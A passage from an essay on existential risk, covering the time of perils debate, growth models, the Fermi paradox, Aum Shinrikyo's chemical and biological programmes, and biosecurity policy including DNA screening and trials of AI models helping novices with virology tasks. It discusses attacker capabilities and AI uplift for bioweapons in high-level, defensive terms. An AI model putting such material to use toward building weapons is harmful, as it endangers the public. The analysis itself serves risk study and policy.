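Sagan and Ord think the answer is greater wisdom. Ord hopes that humanity as a whole will acquire virtues such as patience and unity, even if individuals change little. Thorstad replies that neither says much about how this would happen or how far it would reduce the risk. Unity might lead governments to care about everyone in the world, but several countries each contain at least 5 per cent of the world's people, so their governments would be considering at most 20 times as many people as before. Thorstad thinks this is far less than is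 needed. This is not his best argument, because unity could also end arms races, a benefit that has little to do with how many people each government considers. He argues more convincingly that voters would probably reject a government much more patient than themselves.

The most commonly proposed escape is to settle other planets. Sagan thought every surviving civilisation would have to become spacefaring, and Ćirković has argued this is humanity's only long-term option. If ten settlements each faced an independent 20 per cent risk per century, the chance of losing all ten in the same century would be about one in ten million, and the survivors could resettle the rest.

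The protection that space settlements offer depends on their risks being independent. The risks from asteroids and supervolcanoes would be, but Ord puts the natural risk over the next century at only one in 10,000. He and other pessimists attribute much of the remaining risk to engineered pandemics and hostile AI. Thorstad asks whether people who could release a pathogen that killed everyone on Earth would really be unable to get it to Mars, or whether an AI that had taken over the Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists". Settlements many light years apart would have years of warning, but they are millennia in the future, so they cannot end a short time of perils. Some writers think settling space would add to the danger by giving people new things to fight over.

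In 2022 Thorstad called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false". A later version of the paper, *High risk, low reward*, argues more cautiously that the hypothesis is not well supported. His arguments justify only the weaker claim, because showing that three explanations of why risk would fall are incomplete does not show that risk will stay high. Both versions also omit another important explanation, that AI could put civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks.

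Carl Shulman, whose view *Duration of the time of perils* summarises, offers mechanisms more concrete than wisdom. He expects the rate of catastrophe to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. Wealth and technology would protect people from natural disasters. Cheap, ubiquitous detection, barriers and sterilisation would make them immune to biological threats, and countries that stayed out of a nuclear war could withstand the nuclear winter. Local production would let industry regrow after a disruption. In Sotos's terms, universal detection and sterilisation would cut P towards zero however many hostile biologists there were. This is a serious answer to Thorstad's demand for a mechanism, but it is still a forecast. It also covers only known dangers, and an invention nobody has thought of yet may need a different defence.

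Another reply does not depend on a forecast. As with the two possible values of EP, a person who gives the time of perils hypothesis only a 10 per cent chance should still think that most of humanity's prospects of long survival depend on it. On Thorstad's own figures, if two perilous centuries are followed by a risk of 0.01 per cent per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries, so a 10 per cent chance of that outcome is still worth 16 centuries.

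How long the period would last is guesswork. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* estimates the size of a biological time of perils from forecasts of pandemics up to 2100, and assumes that this period ends when what the paper calls the current epistemic regime ends. Apart from a collapse with some other cause, the main way that regime could end is a dramatic transformation of the economy, most likely through AI. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, gave such a transformation a median probability of 2.75 per cent, while AI specialists gave it 25 per cent.

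### Whether faster growth shortens the danger

Aschenbrenner proposed another way for the risk to fall, in a 2020 model that Thorstad considers among the best arguments for the time of perils. In the model, risk rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. As people get richer, they gain less from each extra purchase and have more reason to protect their lives, so they move workers and research into safety. Risk first rises and then falls, as some economists say pollution does when countries get richer (the "environmental Kuznets curve").

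Thorstad objects that the risks that worry pessimists most come from technology, not consumption. He also doubts that money can always buy safety. Protecting the Earth from asteroids would require a way to deflect them, but Ord and others think research into deflection is unwise, since the same methods could steer an asteroid towards us. The result also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, but each country would rather leave the expense to others.

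More recent work by Trammell and Aschenbrenner answers the objection about consumption by making the hazard rate depend directly on the level of technology. It extends the earlier example of a weapon that arrives before its defence. Danger builds up for as long as a civilisation remains at a dangerous level of technology, so passing through every level twice as fast halves X. Stopping is the worst choice in the long run, because the hazard rate then never falls and survival eventually becomes impossible. Growth may still raise the risk over the next few decades, so the people with a reason to slow down may be those who care mainly about the near future.

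The result can fail if safety measures improve at a pace that doesn't depend on how fast technology grows. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard rate is the level of technology multiplied by a policy factor that shrinks over time as 1/(1 + t)². If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, X is 2 and the chance of lasting survival is about 14 per cent. If it grows as (1 + t) to the power of 1.5, X is infinite and the chance is zero. The example has practical relevance because laws and treaties often take a fixed amount of time to negotiate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that a planner who chose policy optimally would spend more on safety when growth was faster, even without caring much about the distant future. Thorstad's point about countries leaving the expense to one another applies here too.

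The discussion so far concerns state risk, which builds up with time spent at a given level of technology. Sotos's model describes this kind of risk, because each year in which 10,000 people have the means adds the same risk. Transition risk comes from the act of developing something new, such as switching on an AI whose effects are unknown. In the simplest case, the total transition risk does not depend on how fast development happens. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the earlier model, used Bostrom's urn to make the same point, that drawing the balls faster brings the black ball sooner but does not make it more likely. If experiments are more dangerous when many run at once, however, faster development increases the total.

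*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) applies the distinction to AI. Its reference scenario has a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe, and state risk makes up half of the cumulative hazard. If research moved fast enough to eliminate the state risk without losing any safety knowledge, the probability would still be 50 per cent. But some knowledge would be lost, because faster research gives safety work fewer months to progress before each new level of capability.

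In another forum discussion, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a commenter doubts that the argument for speed holds if the peak of risk is very high. Suppose the present risk is 0.01 per cent a year, and reaching a safe future requires a transition that humanity has a 37 per cent chance of surviving. Waiting 1,000 years adds only a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, which could be worth accepting if people use the time to make the transition safer. If they learn nothing, they face the same transition later and have taken the extra risk without any benefit. The commenter would prefer to spend a larger share of resources on safety without slowing growth, which avoids the choice between speed and delay.

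Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude, in the abstract of a version dated December 2025, that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Like Deutsch's objection, this is a stronger argument against halting technology in general than against holding back a few dangerous lines of research. Faster work in biotechnology, for example, might increase E long before it produced the defences that reduce P.

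### What the silence of the galaxy can show

If civilisations usually destroy themselves, that might explain why we have never met another one. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked why we see no sign of advanced civilisations if they exist in our galaxy, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox. Robin Hanson calls one kind of answer the Great Filter. On this view, there must be at least one step between lifeless matter and a civilisation that spreads across the stars which almost nothing gets past. The step could lie behind us, for example in the origin of life, or ahead of us.

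Sotos thinks biotechnology could be the filter. In his model, half of all civilisations remain after one median survival time, a quarter after two, and about one in 10²⁴ after 80. If the median is 700 years, 80 median survival times last 56,000 years, a very short time in the history of a galaxy.

The extreme figure depends on every civilisation having the same constant EP. If just one in a million reduced its risk almost to zero, about one in a million would last, 10¹⁸ times Sotos's figure. If even one survivor spread widely, we might detect it. Cooper's version has the same weakness, since he claims that every species self-destructs.

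Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, infer a limit on civilisations' lifespans from the lack of detected signals from other civilisations. They take about a million Earth-like planets, each habitable for about five billion years, and assume that every one produces a technological civilisation once. If each civilisation lasts L years, the expected number in existence at any moment is L divided by 5,000. If that number is no more than one, L is at most 5,000 years.

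The 5,000-year limit is far from firm. Even if three other civilisations existed on average at any moment, there would by chance be none about 5 per cent of the time, so lifespans of 15,000 years are possible. Rahvar and Rouhani also calculate that two civilisations existing at the same time would need to last roughly 100,000 years or more to have a good chance of finding each other. They accept that lifespans between 5,000 and 100,000 years would also be consistent with our having detected no one. Estimates of the number of Earth-like planets range from about 100,000 to 10 million, so the limit could be ten times higher or lower.

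The assumption that every such planet produces a technological civilisation matters more. Rahvar and Rouhani defend it by arguing that evolution tends towards complexity, but the Earth is the only known case, and we could not have found ourselves on a planet where no civilisation arose. If one suitable planet in 1,000 produces a civilisation, the limit rises to five million years. The silence constrains only the product of how often civilisations arise and how long they last. Any that have gone quiet may have killed themselves, lost their technology or stopped broadcasting, and we cannot tell which from the silence.

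## Aum Shinrikyo and the supply of people who would use such power

Sotos's P depends partly on how many people would end civilisation if they could. Evidence on that is scarce, and much of it comes from Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. Aum wanted to bring about the end of the world. It had money, scientists and several years with little police interference, and the subway attack killed 13 people.

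### From a yoga studio to nerve gas

Chizuo Matsumoto, a partly blind acupuncturist, founded a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s and later took the name Shoko Asahara. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, he at first predicted an apocalypse that he and his followers could avert. Later he taught that it was inevitable and that only they would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it by launching attacks. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the sect aimed to take over Japan and then the world, and came to expect that the United States would start Armageddon by going to war with Japan.

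Aum's violence began with the cover-up of an accident in 1988, when a follower drowned during a ritual and Asahara had the body burned in secret. The next year members killed the dead man's best friend, who wanted to leave the group, and then a lawyer representing members' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son. In 1990 Aum spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won almost no votes. Bleek thinks this humiliation made the leaders switch from planning to survive the apocalypse to planning to start it.

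By 1995 Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan. *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* puts the worldwide total at about 50,000, most of them in Russia, and the sect's assets at more than $1 billion. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a doctor. Some of the sect's other projects were more far-fetched. Members studied Nikola Tesla's writings on earthquake machines, and the sect bought land in Australia where it hoped to find uranium. In 1992 some members went to the Congo to look for the Ebola virus, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*.

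Between 1990 and 1993, Aum repeatedly released what it hoped was botulinum toxin or anthrax in and around Tokyo. As far as anyone knows, these releases harmed nobody. Members who accidentally inhaled the material were unaffected, and one who reportedly fell into a production tank nearly drowned but did not become ill.

Its chemists did better, making enough sarin for an attack on the judges in a commercial dispute involving the sect. The judges survived, but the wind shifted and the gas killed eight people in a nearby apartment building, according to Fox News' *Study*. The usual count for the later subway attack is 13 dead and 6,252 injured, though the US State Department, cited in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo*, gives 12 dead and about 6,000 people who sought medical attention.

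### Why a rich and determined group fell short

Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, led a team that interviewed Aum's former leaders, some of them on death row. The team's report, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), is the fullest account of the weapons programmes.

The biologists mainly lacked tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by practice and can hardly learn from a book. Danzig said at the report's launch that a biological programme needs "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The head of Aum's programme had studied viruses and had little experience with bacteria. His credentials made him look well qualified, which is another reason to distrust Sotos's use of published papers to count the people able to end civilisation.

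Secrecy made the shortage of skill worse. The CNAS team's conclusions, reprinted in Wittes (2011), *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*, include the finding that the leaders did most of the key work themselves. This kept the programme hidden but prevented them from using the skills of thousands of other members. The sect's hierarchy let Asahara start and fund a programme without asking anyone, but it also gave money and authority to people with poor judgement. They produced material by the tonne without evidence that it was dangerous.

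In 1990 police arrested three Aum leaders for a fraudulent land purchase, unaware that the group was building a chemical weapons plant on the site. The leaders took the arrests as a sign of an imminent raid and dismantled their chemical and biological facilities, and they did not resume the biological work until 1992. Bostrom is right that punishment will not deter everyone, but fear of a raid disrupted Aum's work even though the threat of punishment had not stopped it. Better policing might have ended the programme. In 1993 neighbours complained of a foul smell from one of Aum's buildings, and officers took samples that nobody tested until after the subway attack. Japan also had no law that specifically banned making poison gas.

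Asahara came to believe that Americans had exaggerated the danger of bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time. Bleek concludes, more sensibly, that biological attacks are harder than people often suppose. Aum probably never obtained a dangerous strain of either organism. Even with one, it would have struggled to grow the organism, avoid infecting its own members and spread it. Danzig's team was less reassured, because Aum kept trying after repeated accidents and failures, and its chemists eventually succeeded. A group's failed attempt may therefore be followed by a more effective one.

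After 1995, many experts expected another group to carry out the mass-casualty attack that Aum could not. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that several senior public figures and political scientists predicted one with unconventional weapons within five or ten years. Peter Bergen, in *CTC Sentinel* (2026), finds only crude attempts since then. Al-Qaeda in Iraq put chlorine in its bombs, but only the explosions killed people. Islamic State had about 30,000 fighters and at one point ruled more people than live in New York City, yet its mustard gas was weaker than the gas used in the First World War.

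### What past violence reveals about motives

Aum is good evidence that the apocalyptic residual exists. About a dozen members of the inner circle personally carried out the killings and the releases. Japan then had about 125 million people, so this is roughly one person in ten million, a tenth of the fraction that Bostrom finds plausible. The comparison is very rough, because choosing Japan for having had Aum makes the fraction too high, and counting only those who acted leaves out anyone who had the same wish but no leader or laboratory.

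It is also unclear whether all of the dozen belong in the residual. They expected to survive the apocalypse, and might have been unwilling to use a weapon that would kill them too. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* separates goals from motives and lists four possible goals: to kill a large part of humanity, to destroy civilisation, to set off global violence or an apocalyptic war, and to cause human extinction. Aum wanted an apocalyptic war. People with any of these goals could cause devastation in Bostrom's sense, so counting only those who want extinction would give too low a number for his purposes.

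Why would anyone want such a thing? Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, describe three families of belief that could lead a group to it:

- Cathartic utopianism holds that a corrupt world must perish so that a better one can replace it. Aum is an example. Many believers are content to wait for the end, and only those who think they must bring it about are dangerous.
- Extreme environmentalism holds that humanity, or at least civilisation, must go so that the rest of nature can flourish. A group called RISE planned to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries. Theodore Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, would have been satisfied with the end of civilisation.
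- Strong negative utilitarianism holds that reducing suffering matters above all, which could make it seem kind to end all human life. Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has explicitly adopted this view.

Individuals may also have private reasons, such as delusions or despair that turns into hatred of everyone. Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people would decide to exterminate humanity. Bostrom's figure of one in a million implies 8,000 people, about a thousand times as many, and the available data do little to narrow this range.

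Records of terrorism and mass murder show that some people will kill strangers at the cost of their own lives, and that many terrorists are educated. Bergen and a colleague studied 79 jihadists behind five major attacks on Western targets. More than half had been to university, and more than half of those had studied science or technology. The attacks were unusually ambitious, so their planners were probably better educated than most terrorists.

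We can learn much less from the records about what people would do with greater power. Killers mostly use what is available and reliable. In 2016 a man with semi-automatic weapons and no training from any terrorist group killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando. That is about ten times as many as died from the anthrax letters of 2001, which the FBI attributed to Bruce Ivins, one of the leading biological weapons researchers in the United States. The gunman might have used a more destructive weapon if he had had one. But people willing to kill 49 others may not be willing to kill everyone, since most terrorists claim to fight for somebody. Someone who wants to kill everyone but sees no way to do it may never appear in the records.

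### Why it matters whether the work needs a group

Kallenborn and Ackerman are less worried than one might expect from the number of disturbed individuals, because ending civilisation currently takes several people working together, and in most cases all of them would have to share that aim. People join ordinary terrorist groups out of family loyalty, love or a taste for excitement, but few would agree to destroy the world for such reasons. The group would therefore need a shared ideology, and few ideologies call for the end of the world.

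The need for a group would shrink the pool of attackers enormously if groups formed at random. If one person in a million is willing, the chance that five randomly chosen colleagues are all willing is one in 10³⁰. But real groups form because people look for others who agree with them, or persuade those who do not. Aum's leaders recruited people who wanted meaning in their lives, rather than people who already wanted an apocalypse, and led them by degrees into murder, after which leaving was dangerous. They persuaded, isolated or killed those who objected. Ordinary members staffed the weapons plants, often probably without knowing what they were making. The need for a group still shrinks the pool of attackers, but a charismatic leader can overcome it with far fewer true believers than the size of the organisation suggests.

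Kallenborn and Ackerman see three ways in which terrorists might cause extinction or a global collapse. First, terrorists could attack directly. Kallenborn and Ackerman think engineered microbes are the only existing weapon that could give a small group that much power by itself. Terrorists could not plausibly collect enough nuclear weapons, though they might trick states into using theirs. Second, terrorists could sabotage a protective measure, such as a mission to deflect an asteroid. This takes far less skill but works only if an asteroid is already on its way. Third, an attack with limited aims might do unintended systemic harm. If terrorists released an engineered pathogen, frightened governments might ban the research needed to stop a worse natural pandemic later.

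In each case, either the attackers need extraordinary ability or a great deal else has to go wrong. Kallenborn and Ackerman therefore think it extremely unlikely that terrorists will cause extinction or a global collapse in the near to medium term. Their judgement is preliminary, and they don't give a probability. Their threshold is also much higher than Bostrom's, since an attack could kill 1.2 billion people without causing extinction or collapse. They accept that new technology, including AI, could lower the barriers considerably.

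The most important barrier is the need for several people. Suppose that 8,000 people are willing to end civilisation and that one in 1,000 of them has the necessary skills. If an attack takes a team of five, the eight skilled people would have to find one another across the world without alerting the police. If a new tool lets one skilled person do everything, all eight can try independently. If the tool also supplies the skill, all 8,000 can try. The number of possible attacks would then have risen from perhaps none to thousands without anyone becoming more hostile.

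Such a tool would also remove some of the problems that hampered Aum. Someone working alone would not have to manage rivals, silence doubters or choose between keeping the plan secret and bringing in experts. The police would also lose the chance of an informer inside the group. A lone attacker would still lack Aum's money and might lack its persistence. Severe delusions, for example, could make someone want to end the world but leave them unable to do a year of careful work. These limits would offer less protection as the work became easier.

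### The effect of reducing the number of willing people

If it is hard to keep destructive technology from spreading, an obvious alternative is to make fewer people want to use it. Bostrom guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, but the figure depends on how large the residual is. He assumes that the number of attackers needed is about equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude. Halving a residual of R people then cuts the risk by a fraction of about 0.3/d, where d = log₁₀ R.

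With 8,000 people in the residual, d is about 3.9 and the fall is just under 8 per cent. Bostrom's figures of 10 and 5 per cent correspond to residuals of 1,000 and one million people. Halving the risk requires halving d, which means reducing R to its square root. A residual of 8,000 would have to shrink to about 90, so almost 99 per cent of its members would have to change their minds.

The small percentage is an average over very different cases. Bostrom suggests that a new weapon might be about equally likely to let one person kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Reaching 1.2 billion deaths would take 1,200, 120, 12, two or one successful attackers respectively. If everyone who tried succeeded, cutting the residual from 8,000 to 4,000 would still leave enough attackers to reach that total with any of the five weapons. The cut would help only if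 the number needed were between 4,000 and 8,000.

This calculation considers whether devastation ever happens, but not when. Suppose the residual causes a 10 per cent risk of devastation each year and a defence will be ready in ten years. The chance of devastation before then is 65 per cent. Halving the residual halves the annual risk and lowers that chance to 40 per cent, a reduction of more than a third. Bostrom's estimate is therefore too pessimistic when attacks are rare and a defence is coming, though it is reasonable for a weapon so easy to use that everyone in the residual would soon do so.

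Reducing hostility can substantially lower the risk when few people have access to a destructive technology. Suppose that only 5,000 laboratory specialists can use a dangerous technique and that one person in a million is hostile. The chance that any of the specialists is hostile is about 0.5 per cent, and halving the hostile fraction halves that chance. The risk falls almost in proportion to hostility whenever the expected number of hostile people with access is well below one. Halving hostility helps much less when thousands of hostile people have access, because thousands would remain.

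Bostrom makes an exception for a dangerous technology that needs special equipment and expertise for its first few years. Screening applicants to the relevant laboratories during that time could reduce the risk substantially while others prepare more lasting protection. Screening is also practical for so few people. A check that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of people would flag 80 million worldwide, but only 50 among 5,000 specialists, and their employers could look into each case.

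It would not catch everyone. If the FBI was right about Ivins, the anthrax letters came from someone who already had access to highly secure laboratories. Insiders can also help outsiders. Aum seems to have obtained its anthrax, a harmless vaccine strain, from a sympathiser.

Screening for hostility does not prevent accidents either. In *Who would destroy the world?* (2016), Torres asks what sort of agent would cause an existential catastrophe, either intentionally or by accident. Torres calls these terror and error in *Agential Risks* (2016). If powerful technologies become widely accessible, error could be the greater threat. Suppose a million people have access to one, and one of them is hostile. If each of the others has a one in 10,000 chance per year of making a catastrophic mistake, there will be about 100 such mistakes a year. Torres also suggests that wide access would matter little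 if everyone could be made peaceful, but peaceful people could still make catastrophic mistakes.

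## Engineered pathogens and the attempt to put defence first

Biology is the leading real candidate for a Type-1 vulnerability, mainly because pathogens reproduce. Aum's sarin harmed only the people it reached, whereas someone with a contagious disease can infect others far from the original release. A small group could therefore do enormous harm with a small amount of pathogen. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people, and smallpox killed about three in ten of those it infected. Covid-19 was much milder. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that it caused about 15 million deaths by the end of 2021, one-eightieth of the devastation threshold.

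Governments can guard fissile material because few people have a legitimate use for it. But hospitals, universities and drug companies all need biological equipment. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that some toolkits for assembling and growing proteins and viruses cost a few hundred dollars online. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates misuse of the company's AI models, points out in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the information used to make a weapon can also be used to make a vaccine.

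### Horsepox and the falling barriers

For decades, anyone who wanted a dangerous virus had to find it in nature or get it from a laboratory. DNA synthesis, the chemical manufacture of genetic material to order, weakens that barrier. DiEuliis (2017) explains in *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited* that the genetic sequences of many pathogens are freely available, so an attacker might not need a sample.

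In 2017 Canadian researchers revealed that they had reconstructed horsepox, an extinct virus, for about $100,000 using mail-order DNA, according to a podcast transcript on Podchaser. Horsepox is not known to be a serious danger to people, but it is related to smallpox, which WHO declared eradicated in 1980. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially keep smallpox, but guarding their stocks is less useful if someone else can rebuild the virus.

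The project showed that money and access to samples were no longer much of an obstacle. It was weaker evidence about whether skill still was, because the researchers were experienced poxvirus specialists. A WHO advisory committee nevertheless reported that the work had not required exceptional knowledge, funds or time. That may be true only for trained virologists.

### Whether AI can supply the missing skill

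Aum's biologists lacked practical skill, and language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, might now provide some of it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

The best direct evidence comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Four people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, against five without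 (6.6 per cent).

Too few people finished for the trial to show that the models were useless. The true success rate with models could plausibly have been between a quarter and 2.6 times the rate without them. Specialists and superforecasters had expected 27 per cent of the model users and 12 per cent of the others to succeed. Hong and colleagues pooled the results across all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is good evidence against a very large effect from those models on those users. The tasks were easier than a real project because the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain their own materials.

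In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined one of the tasks using the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They found that only 29 of the people with models had used a combination of materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41 per cent) succeeded. The original analysis had suggested that 56 people chose suitable materials, which put the success rate at 21 per cent and made poor bench skills look like the main problem. The 29 may have been abler than the rest, so better advice might not have raised everyone's success rate to 41 per cent. But bad advice was clearly part of the problem, and 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

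Models look much stronger on written tests. In the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to troubleshoot experiments, leading experts averaged 22 per cent on portions of the test, according to the Hindustan Times article. Novices using models scored 28 per cent, and recent models working alone scored between 55 and 61 per cent. Novices using models may do worse than the models alone because they ask poor questions and fail to recognise wrong answers.

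Models are weaker at deciding what to do next in a real laboratory. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records behind 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratories had decided. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduced a test of 100 routine laboratory tasks. Neither test measures how much a novice can achieve with a model's help. As of November 2026, nobody seems to have published a trial like Hong's with that year's models.

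Some specialists think people rely too much on the skill barrier. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Hong's trial gives this some support, since more than half of the participants without models learned to keep human cells alive, which experts had expected to be hard without a mentor. But very few completed the whole sequence, and an attacker would have to do that and more.

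AI companies can refuse dangerous requests and vet people who want access to advanced biological capabilities. These controls work only while the company runs the model itself, because users can remove the safeguards from a model they can download.

### Screening orders for DNA

Whatever advice an attacker gets, a design is harmless until someone turns it into physical material, so the companies that sell synthetic DNA are a natural place for a check. A supplier compares each order with sequences linked to known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it investigates the customer before deciding whether to fill the order.

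DNA suppliers began screening orders voluntarily. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to the chemical synthesis of poliovirus in 2002, after which private groups developed screening software. The gaps were obvious by 2006, when a *Guardian* reporter ordered part of the smallpox genome by post, as The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* recounts. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA company, describes screening today as largely an honour system. He writes that screening is expensive and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it may win the business.

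In the United States, a 2024 framework required scientists with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it in May 2025, and the replacement was released on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new rules, which come fully into force in October 2027. Suppliers to federally funded scientists must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems. Benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, must run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised. Scientists who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

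The rules still don't cover private buyers. Two bills before Congress, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, could change that. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American DNA companies in signing an open letter supporting a legal requirement, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

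In the United Kingdom, guidance published in October 2024 asks suppliers to screen but does not compel them. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act, published in December 2025, would make screening a legal duty across the EU. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want access to the American market. Institute for Progress' *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* puts the United States' share of the world's synthetic biology industry at about 40 per cent. But about 34 per cent of DNA suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, and one careless supplier anywhere could be enough for an attacker.

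*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) proposes that by 2030 more than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen orders and 90 per cent should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 per cent screened and nine in ten of those caught a dangerous order, an attacker who chose a supplier at random would face a 72 per cent chance of being caught. But an attacker who could try five suppliers without consequences would have an 81 per cent chance of getting at least one order through. If the first supplier to notice tells the police, the attacker may not be able to try another, so the new American duty to report flagged orders could matter as much as better software.

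Screening software also needs constant updates. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes a 2025 study in which some protein sequences redesigned by AI evaded the software in computer tests. Screening companies issued fixes before the study appeared, and nobody had shown that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous. In August 2026 another team reported that AI had designed the genomes of 16 working viruses that infect bacteria. Comparing sequences with a list of known threats will become less reliable as designs move further from anything found in nature.

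*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports specialists' reactions to the American policy. Drew Endy of Stanford University considers verified screening a real advance over voluntary screening, but is unsure whether NIST will get enough money to do its part. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also welcomes the policy, though he thinks the minimum length leaves a loophole. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that scientists can alter organisms without ordering new DNA, and that many older benchtop machines are already in use. Screening can make an attack harder, but it cannot replace preparing for an outbreak.

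### A treaty without inspectors

Screening is aimed at individuals and small groups. The main restraint on states is the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975 and now has nearly 190 members. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons and requires countries that join to outlaw them at home. It has no system for verifying that members comply.

The Soviet Union helped to launch the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax killed dozens of people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the deaths did not expose the programme at the time. Investigators later found that the victims had been in a line downwind of a military plant.

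Verification is hard because the treaty permits work on dangerous organisms for peaceful purposes, including defence. Inspectors can measure uranium at a nuclear plant, but in a biology laboratory they may find the same organism and equipment whether the scientists plan to make a vaccine or a weapon. The scientists can also destroy a small stock before inspectors arrive. Negotiators worked on an inspection system for several years, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would miss cheats while exposing commercial secrets and biodefence work. Members have discussed verification again since 2022.

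The treaty is still worth having. It makes biological weapons illegitimate, so a government that wants them must hide the work from its own scientists and allies, any of whom might reveal it. The weapons are also unattractive to most armies because a contagious disease can spread back to the country that released it. That risk weakens the incentive behind a Type-2a vulnerability but will not deter someone who wants everybody to die.

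### Why scientists could agree on mirror bacteria

Scientists have gone further with one possible technology and asked that nobody develop it. Many biological molecules can exist in left- and right-handed forms, and all known organisms use the same hand for each main type. Natural proteins, for example, are made of left-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite forms throughout. In the December 2024 *Science* article *Confronting risks of mirror life*, 38 scientists warned against making one, including some who had worked towards mirror cells.

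The scientists worry that immune systems, which recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, might fail to respond to a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not be able to attack it either. It could then spread through people, animals and plants at once. Nobody can make a mirror bacterium yet, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade. They recommended that researchers not try, and that funders not pay for the work, unless strong new evidence shows that it would be safe.

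Meetings in Paris and Manchester followed in 2025, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a moratorium. Most of the argument since then has been about which research to restrict. Single mirror molecules cannot reproduce, and they could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The original warning did not propose restricting that research. But some of the more advanced tools for making mirror molecules would also be steps towards a mirror cell.

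Restraint was possible here because it required giving up so little. No company depended on mirror bacteria, no army had much reason to want an organism that could infect its own country, and the most promising medical uses did not require a living cell. Few laboratories had the necessary skills, so a warning from leading specialists reached most of the people whose decisions mattered. The specialists could also speak openly, because knowing that mirror bacteria may be dangerous gives little help in building them. In Bostrom's story, Szilard could not explain his fears without revealing how to make the weapon.

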